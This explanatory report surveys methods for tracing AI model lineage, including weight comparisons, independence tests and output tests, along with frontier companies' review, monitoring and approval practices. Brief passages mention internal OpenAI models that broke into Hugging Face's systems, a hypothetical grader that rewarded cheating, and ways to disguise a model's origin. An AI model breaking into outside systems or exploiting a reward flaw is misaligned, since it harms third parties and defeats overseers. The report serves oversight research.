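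A program computes the distance between every pair of models and groups close ones into families. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a parent from a child. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For a layer whose weights *w* have mean *μ*, it is

*k* = E[(*w* − *μ*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *μ*)²])².

They found that kurtosis, summed over a model's layers, rises almost steadily during broad training and falls almost steadily during narrow training. If fine-tuning links two models, the one with the higher total is therefore probably the parent. The program then looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis totals.

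Suppose the distances are 3 between S and R, 1 between R and R2, and 3.4 between S and R2. The shortest tree joins S to R and R to R2. If the kurtosis totals are 410 for S, 402 for R and 399 for R2, and all the training was narrow, the program correctly recovers S → R → R2.

The researchers counted a link as correct only if it joined the right two models in the right direction. On 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five families, 94% of links were correct. The figure fell to 83% for a collection that mixed full fine-tuning with LoRA, the adapter method described earlier. The program also found all but one of the links between five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but only because the researchers had labelled the versions' training as broad, which reverses the kurtosis rule. Perhaps nobody knows which label suits "assistant-new", and it isn't obvious which one suits R,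 since the experiments did not include reinforcement learning or language models.

Merged adapters leave a more specific trace. If an engineer makes L by merging a rank-32 adapter into R, the difference between L and R has a rank of at most 32 in each layer. The difference between L and S would normally have a much higher rank, because ordinary training changes a matrix in every direction. A low-rank difference from R is therefore strong evidence that R is L's direct parent, or that both models were made by merging adapters into the same base. With LoRA models of varying rank, Horwitz and colleagues recovered every link by comparing ranks, but only 78% by ordinary distance.

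### Testing for independence

Judging whether the distance between two models' weights is small requires a standard of comparison. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They test the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separate random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

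Their test relies on the fact that the order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary. Someone could swap units 5 and 9 together with all their connections, and the model would give exactly the same outputs. If R and X are independent, R's actual order should therefore match X's no better than a random order would. The program shuffles R's units 99 times, measures the distance to X each time, and computes

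*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as close to X) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If every shuffled copy is further from X than R is, *p* is 0.01, meaning that independent models would match this closely only 1% of the time. The probability that the models are independent also depends on how plausible a relationship was beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 1%.

With 5,000 unrelated candidates, a p-value threshold of 0.01 would produce about 50 false matches. Keeping the risk of any false match at 1% would require a threshold of two in a million, which 99 shuffles can't reach. Zhu and colleagues also have a faster test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same order. Its p-values can be smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁷. Among 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, it detected all 69 related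 pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its ancestor Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture, data and method but different random starting weights and data order. The tests did not identify them as related, so training two models the same way is not enough to produce a match.

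Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, which is a problem for the imaginary developer because nearly all its models are related. "assistant-new" would probably get a tiny p-value against S, R, R2, F and M, since all of them descend from B. The tests would be most useful for showing that a model came from outside the company.

The developer needs a finer measure to choose among close relatives. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compare the main directions of each weight matrix in two models and focus on those that have rotated most. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its similarity to the original was 0.976 after training on a tenth of a dataset and 0.889 after training on all of it. Three older measures stayed above 0.99 in both cases. A low score on the finer measure does not rule out a relationship, since Qwen3-4B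 scored only 0.208 against its instruction-tuned version.

### Counting differing bits

Wang and colleagues were trying to save storage space. Their system, later renamed ZipLLM, stores a fine-tuned model as its differences from a base model, so it needs to know which base to use. When the metadata does not say, the system compares the stored bits. The bit distance between two models with weights *w* and *ŵ* is

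*D* = (1/*n*) Σ H(*wᵢ*, *ŵᵢ*),

where H counts the bits that differ between two numbers. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the first weights from the example look like this, with the sign, exponent and fraction separated:

```
R     0.020    0 01111001 0100100
R2    0.021    0 01111001 0101100    1 bit differs from R
X    -0.018    1 01111001 0010011    6 bits differ from R
```

The researchers found average distances above 6 for models from different families, but only about 4 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which they count as separate families. They therefore set the threshold at 4, which classified 93.5% of pairs correctly. According to their simulations, some heavily fine-tuned models would be at a distance of up to 6 from their base model, so a threshold of 4 misses some related models.

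The method needs matching tensor shapes and number formats, so it can't directly compare Q with R. But the system cut the storage for 1,742 models by almost half, and a company that compressed its checkpoints this way would also get a rough check on its lineage records with almost no extra work.

### Disguised weights and merged models

An engineer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units. The outputs would stay the same, but a position-by-position comparison would fail. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this by multiplying the matrix that leads into a block's hidden units by the one that leads out. If *P* is the shuffle, then

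(*W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ)(*PW*ᵢₙ) = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ,

so the shuffle cancels out. Training gives these products a similar pattern along the diagonal in all models of this type, related or not. Thakur and Khoury subtract that shared part and compare what remains, block by block. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

In two small benchmarks, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The related models included fine-tuned, pruned, quantized and LoRA-merged models. The language models in the benchmarks had only about 30 million parameters, but the method also correctly identified which of ten public models were related to Llama 2 (three were and seven were not). The method requires both models to have the same width and number of layers.

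Zhu and colleagues have a second test for models with different architectures. It detected the link between Llama 2 and a descendant even after they retrained one of the descendant's layers from scratch. They give no mathematical guarantee that the test's p-values are valid, but on 141 independent pairs the p-values were roughly uniform, as valid ones should be.

Merges raise the further question of proportions, which an ordinary lineage record may not contain. Bin Adil and Aamir found that their tool, modelDNA, could recover them from a small sample of weights. Suppose one weight is 0.021 in R2, 0.011 in F and 0.018 in M. If *α* is R2's share of the merge, then

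*α* = (0.018 − 0.011) / (0.021 − 0.011) = 0.7.

A single weight could give this answer by chance, so the tool finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix. For Monarch-7B, a public merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An engineer who had lost the record of M could use such an estimate to guess the original settings, repeat the merge and compare hashes.

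The engineer would have to include the right parents among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent but included its grandparents, the tool divided the shares among the older ancestors. It correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but the shares did not show how the model had been made.

### Using only a model's outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for investigators who can send prompts to a server but can't read its files. The test sends random prompts to the unknown model, its possible parents and a set of control models, and records the first token of each answer. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which these tokens match.

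Suppose "assistant-new" agrees with R on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 48%. The difference is about six times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The test identifies R as the parent only if R's agreement is significantly higher than that of every other model in the comparison, after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. The researchers got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models tended to give different outputs. Increasing the number of random prompts helped the test find more relationships, but more of the parents it identified were wrong because it began to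 detect similarities unrelated to descent.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls on their more varied set of models, fewer than 10% of the parents the test identified were correct. At the imaginary developer, R2 would be a bad control for R, because a copy of R might agree with R2 nearly as often as with R. Without R2 as a control, the test could confuse the two. It would probably identify the family reliably but the exact checkpoint much less reliably.

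*Stemma* (2026) proposes a newer test that needs only text from the unknown model, along with the probabilities that the suspected parent assigns to each possible next token. A developer has these probabilities for its own models. The test assumes that nobody has changed the unknown model or its server to evade it.

### What survives later changes

The results suggest which changes leave a parent recognisable. They do not show which method is best, because the studies used different models and measures.

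| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Horwitz and colleagues lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy when half the models were 8- or 16-bit copies. In modelDNA, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model. |
| Heavy further training | Zhu and colleagues detected Llemma after 750 billion more tokens. |
| Merging | Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents of every merged image model in a small test. Bin Adil and Aamir also estimated proportions. |
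| Pruning (removing weights) | Horwitz and colleagues lost 4 points with 90% of weights set to zero. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. |
| Distillation into new weights | Thakur and Khoury found that students scored as unrelated to their teachers. |

Distillation is the most serious gap, because D started from its own random weights and no comparison of weights can connect it to R. Output tests are more likely to find the link, since a student learns to imitate its teacher's answers. Weight tests can also work if the student starts from some of the teacher's layers, which is presumably why Zhu and colleagues detected the link between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2.

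Changing a model's depth can also prevent a tool from finding its parent. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that none of the candidates is the model's parent.

### The cost of searching thousands of candidates

Suppose the developer wants to compare "assistant-new" with 5,000 stored checkpoints, each with a trillion parameters at 16 bits. The checkpoints take up 10 petabytes, so a machine that reads 2 gigabytes per second would need 58 days to read them all once. Wang and colleagues can often reduce the candidates to fewer than five by first discarding models with different tensor shapes, but this hardly helps when most of the checkpoints come from the same few architectures.

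Sampling makes the search practical. modelDNA reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix, at positions that are the same for every model with that shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and finishes in about two minutes. The fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes. At that rate, fingerprinting 5,000 models would take a week on one machine and produce 7.5 gigabytes of data. Each new search would then take only a few minutes. Trillion-parameter models would take longer because they have more matrices, but the sample from each matrix would be no larger.

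The developer could compute a fingerprint whenever a job saves a checkpoint and keep the fingerprint after deleting the weights. If a team later deleted S to free up space, investigators could still recognise its descendants.

Output tests take far more compute at this scale. Sending 3,000 prompts to 5,000 candidates means loading every candidate onto GPUs and generating 15 million answers. The developer could reuse the answers in later searches, but it would be more sensible to compare weights first and send prompts only to a short list.

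### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of both models, then correlated the two sets of measurements. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the correlation was 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation. The group's online repository then disappeared, and the argument continued without a neutral party who could rerun the analysis.

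A correlation of 0.927 is limited evidence of copying, because the lists contain one number per layer, which reduces billions of weights to a few dozen values. Chen and colleagues tested a measure of this kind on many public models and found that the scores of independently trained models overlapped substantially with those of models from the same series, such as the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Models in a series share a design and a training method but need not share any weights, so similar training choices can produce similar lists without copying.

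Chen and colleagues' own measure separates the two groups better, but it has a similar weakness as evidence of copying. It correlates the overall size of each layer's matrices, which is almost the same as their spread when the weights average about zero. The improvement may come mainly from including more types of matrix. A high score on either measure is a good reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether one company used another's weights.

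Comparing individual units is more convincing than correlating layer statistics. Zhu and colleagues applied their faster test to Llama 2-70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, compared with 0.571 and 0.539 for two other models with the same architecture. They also have a test for models with different architectures, such as Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, which would have suited the Pangu dispute better than a correlation of layer statistics.

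Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, so their tool, modelDNA, names a parent only when its estimated probability is at least 90%, and treats anything from 50% to 90% as inconclusive. In a benchmark of public models with documented origins, it ranked the right parent first for all 13 descendants and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The benchmark is small, however, and the tool's probabilities come mostly from artificial examples.

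### What a gate gains from a likely parent

A gate that receives an unrecorded model could search the fingerprints and attach the most likely parent to the request. If "assistant-new" is closest to R2, which has no approval, the developer has good reason to block it and question the training team. If it is closest to R, reviewers can compare it with R and apply the developer's rules on whether R's approval carries over.

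The gate should not apply those rules automatically, because weight similarity doesn't reliably show what kind of change someone made. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that a 4-bit copy and a light fine-tune can be equally similar to their parent. Their tool labelled one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a quantized copy because its similarity to the original was 0.9998. If a developer relied on such labels to let quantized copies inherit approvals, it could approve a fine-tuned model that nobody had tested.

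Finding an approved ancestor is also weak evidence that anyone reviewed the model itself. In the earlier example, the last 250 flags were 160 unreviewed models and 90 copies that an approval already covered. Most of the unreviewed models are fine-tunes of approved checkpoints, so suppose a weight comparison finds an approved ancestor for 150 of them and for all 90 copies. Of these 240 models, 62.5% are unreviewed, compared with 64% of all the flagged models.

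## Review and record-keeping inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies publish a good deal about who reviews their models but much less about the records that tie a review to particular weights. They also tend to describe plans alongside current practice.

Models that only staff use are the hardest case, because no public launch prompts a review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that undeployed systems should no longer be governed as if they were completely safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published rules or plans for internal use.

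### Anthropic's central records and temporary approvals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of establishing "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants AI systems to search these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. This was still a target in the version of October 19, 2026.

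If the records include every job that writes a checkpoint, they would provide the list of job outputs needed to search for unreviewed models. The public roadmap doesn't define "critical", so a quick quantization on a spare machine might not count. Anthropic has removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

Anthropic built a working prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, engineers started signing all internal token traffic by attaching a cryptographic code that reveals any later change to the text. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault.

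A check like this could help investigators who have no file to hash. With a log of answers from "assistant-new", the imaginary developer could test whether R's weights produced them. Signatures alone would not settle this, because a server that loaded R2 by mistake could also sign R2's text. A server set up by hand might not sign anything, though the missing signature would then be a clue.

Anthropic has been unusually open about using models before their reviews are finished. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of old roadmap items, includes a February 2026 plan for auditing models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Anthropic would audit a public model before release if it was significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would audit an internal model with notable new risks "within a reasonable period of time" after deployment. Until then, the Responsible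 Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use. The company then has to finish the audit and seek another approval.

Anthropic retired this goal in October 2026, so it doesn't prove what the company does now, although in February Anthropic described its existing practices as fairly similar. A model with a temporary approval and an unfinished audit has been reviewed, but a registry could easily make it look unreviewed. If a company starts using 12 new internal models a year, each under a temporary approval for a month, an average of one model will have an unfinished audit on any given day. If the registry stores only final approvals, a search for unapproved models will flag that model every time. If it stores temporary approvals without an expiry date, nobody will notice when a one-month approval lasts a year. An approval gate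 can enforce "a reasonable period" only after someone sets a specific end date.

### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework says little about which checkpoint a decision covers once training continues. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements in California and the EU, applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

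OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before internal deployment, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. After that, the model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

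R's approval for internal use would correspond to the first of these two reviews. However, OpenAI's research stage can include substantial work before the internal deployment review. In one example, 10,000 agents worked together on a famous mathematics problem. Another company might require approval for the same work, in which case counts of unreviewed models at the two companies would measure different things.

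OpenAI also has a central way to stop research jobs, called Control Room, which its *Safety* news page introduces as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". According to 日本時事新聞, Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. There is a delay because those systems briefly store the result of each permission check. Such a check could also enforce approvals if each permission depended on the checkpoint's content hash.

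OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all inference and training runs that used tools. The company had paused a large group of research workloads and then decided one by one which could resume. It made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as one called Sol. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing which model each job runs. A job might escape monitoring if it ran a descendant of a covered model that had been saved under an unfamiliar name. The developer could reduce this risk by applying the requirement to every descendant in the lineage graph until tests showed that it was unnecessary.

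Knowing exactly which model is running does not make it safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in July 2026, internal models that OpenAI was deliberately testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Approvals can also change after deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose limited internal use revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access. The improvements included more training, so the restored checkpoint was apparently different from the paused one. A registry with a single status per model name would show an approval, a suspension and another approval, but would not show that the weights had changed.

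OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes reviewing training as well as use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI believes companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it regards full safety cases as an aspiration.

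*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. One team writes the safety case, and someone from outside that team writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in it. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, and tamper-proof records should preserve what agents did in training, evaluation and internal deployment. OpenAI said it was implementing these measures.

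In a lineage graph, the safety case and the leaders' approval would be inputs to the job that makes R2, so tracing forward from a flawed safety case would reveal every checkpoint that depended on it. R2 would still need its own approval before anyone used it.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that such approvals may become little more than a formality at companies under pressure to continue. This worry is reasonable, and better records wouldn't remove it, but they would at least preserve the argument and the dissent, so that a later reviewer could see what the leaders knew when they approved the run.

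Google DeepMind's published equivalent is less specific about individual models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's policy for models that reach an "alert threshold", a level of capability that calls for a response. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. An approved plan could cover several checkpoints, so anyone reviewing one of them would also need a record of which weights the plan applied to.

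### Filing a hash before internal use

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that would give an outsider one such record. Before staff could use a checkpoint for anything but safety testing, the developer would have to file its hash with an auditor and wait *X* calendar days. In symbols, ordinary internal use of checkpoint *c* could begin at time *t* only if

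*t* ≥ *t*_filed(*c*) + *X*.

A legislature would set *X*, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. The rule would cover a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed capability level would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

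There are two further exceptions. Continuing to train a checkpoint's own weights would not count as internal use. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage that a newly patched model could counter. The legislature or a standards body would later confirm or revoke this decision.

annawang considered making the wait block further training too, but decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and progress in training methods would pile up during the delay.

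A developer that files checkpoint hashes with an auditor gives away no secrets, because a hash reveals almost nothing about a model, and it can't backdate the filing, because the auditor holds the date. The auditor could also compare the filed hashes, a list the company's own staff don't control, with those in the loading logs. But with the hashes alone, the auditor couldn't tell if engineers were using a checkpoint that nobody had filed.

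Derived checkpoints make the rule harder to apply. Suppose the developer files checkpoint R on November 1, and staff may use it from November 11. On November 9 an engineer quantizes R to make Q, which has a new hash. Under a literal reading of the rule, Q must wait until November 19. annawang mentions the option of starting the clock from a "sufficiently similar" checkpoint, but someone would then have to decide whether Q is similar enough to R, which is the same problem as deciding whether R's approval carries over to Q.

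A developer could also automatically file every checkpoint it saves and decide later which ones to test. The filing date would show how long a checkpoint had existed, but not how long anyone had spent testing it. The exemption for training also needs a limit. A model performs tasks during reinforcement learning, and if those tasks were real engineering problems, staff could use its solutions before the waiting period ended.

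Ten days is short by current standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. METR received access to GPT-5 about four weeks before its release.

Several related proposals appeared within weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included speed limits among five principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes Amodei's waiting period and a shorter one that Anthropic has adopted. Patel (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026) and Brinton (*If it's not safe for the public*) want public release to come first.

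| Proposal | What starts the clock | Wait | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | Filing a hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
| Amodei | End of training | 60 to 90 days | Use in AI research and development |
| Anthropic's commitment | End of training | 14 days | Use in AI research and development |
| Westover | Creation of the model | 6 months | Use in AI research and development |
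| Patel | Public release | At least 90 days | Use in building a successor |
| Brinton | Public release | None | Internal research and development |

A hash gives the clearest starting point. "End of training" is ambiguous because training can resume later, as it did to make R2.

A wait of this kind would not stop research, because researchers could carry on with a slightly older model. If the developer files a new checkpoint every day, its staff always have one that is *X* days old. Gould and Bostock estimate in a simulation that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving AI, and think combining this limit with a wait would be best. These objections concern how much a wait would slow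 AI development, but filing hashes could be worthwhile even with a very short wait because it creates a record.

### The reported GPT-4 test in India

The best-known report of a company skipping a review concerns GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft says that models that cross agreed capability thresholds are reviewed before their first release or downstream deployment, and that GPT-4 was reviewed.

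Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had earlier described evidence of a Bing chatbot in India in late 2022, which gives some independent support that the test took place. Whether the test lacked clearance is less certain. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also mentions the India test, and reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

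Microsoft's account and The New Yorker's could both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test began or reviewed a different checkpoint. To find out, an investigator would need the hash of the checkpoint that Bing loaded, the date of the first request from a user in India, and the date and scope of the board's decision.

A search for lineage gaps would probably have missed this case. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Microsoft presumably knew what it was testing, so the model's history could have been complete. Under the sorting procedure described earlier, the model would have counted as "not approved" rather than "unmatched". The records would also have been split between two companies, and if Microsoft had converted the weights for its own servers, an investigator would have needed a record of the conversion to connect the test with any approval.

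### Finding the models that a training error affected

Sometimes a company reviews a model properly and only later discovers a mistake in its training. Suppose the imaginary developer finds that the program that scored R's answers during reinforcement learning had been rewarding a kind of cheating. The developer should find every training job that ran a faulty version of the program and trace forward from each. Tracing forward only from R could miss affected models, because other jobs may have used the same program and their outputs need not descend from R.

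A faulty model can also affect models that have none of its weights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for an easy way to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, for example in generating data or grading answers, so that developers can undo the effects. Here R affects two models called N and F2:

```
N0, prompts, R as grader  → (reinforcement learning) → N
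R                         → (data generation)        → dataset 31
F, dataset 31             → (fine-tuning)            → F2
```

Comparing weights would not connect N or F2 to R. The lineage graph would, but only if the jobs recorded R as an input. A job can easily fail to record a grader, because it often sends answers to a separate server and receives scores. Its record may then contain the server's address but nothing about the checkpoint the server runs. If the server returned that checkpoint's content hash with each score, the job could save the hash.

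A trace through the lineage records lists the models that an error could have reached, which may be far more than it harmed. If a faulty program scored only 2% of a model's answers, the model might be almost unaffected, but the developer can know this only if it logged that share. It would make sense to test the models in use first and leave abandoned checkpoints until somebody wants to use them.

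Developers can also limit the damage by checking training data before they use it. According to its roadmap, Anthropic examined a representative sample of the data and rewards from its later training stages to see whether they fitted the principles it wants its models to follow. It found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running the check routinely. This is mildly reassuring about those reviews, but a sample can easily miss a rare fault. If one example in 10,000 were faulty, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

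### What outsiders can see

No frontier AI company appears to have published what share of the models its staff use have a registry entry, or what share have been reviewed. Public evidence about skipped reviews therefore comes mostly from incidents, journalists and general impressions. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", but Chan did not give a rate. Incident reports may not provide these figures, since Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

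A METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a partial exception. One of its charts, which Brinton reproduces, plots each internal snapshot at the date when most employees could use it, so readers can see roughly when some unreleased models came into wide use. If the chart also gave each model's approval date, readers could count how many came into use before they were approved.

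More outsiders now have the access needed to collect such figures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, whose remit covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. An assessor could draw 200 models at random from those in gated use and check whether each has an approval matching its hash and purpose. If 190 did, the company could report a rate of 95%, give or take 3 percentage points, without naming any models.
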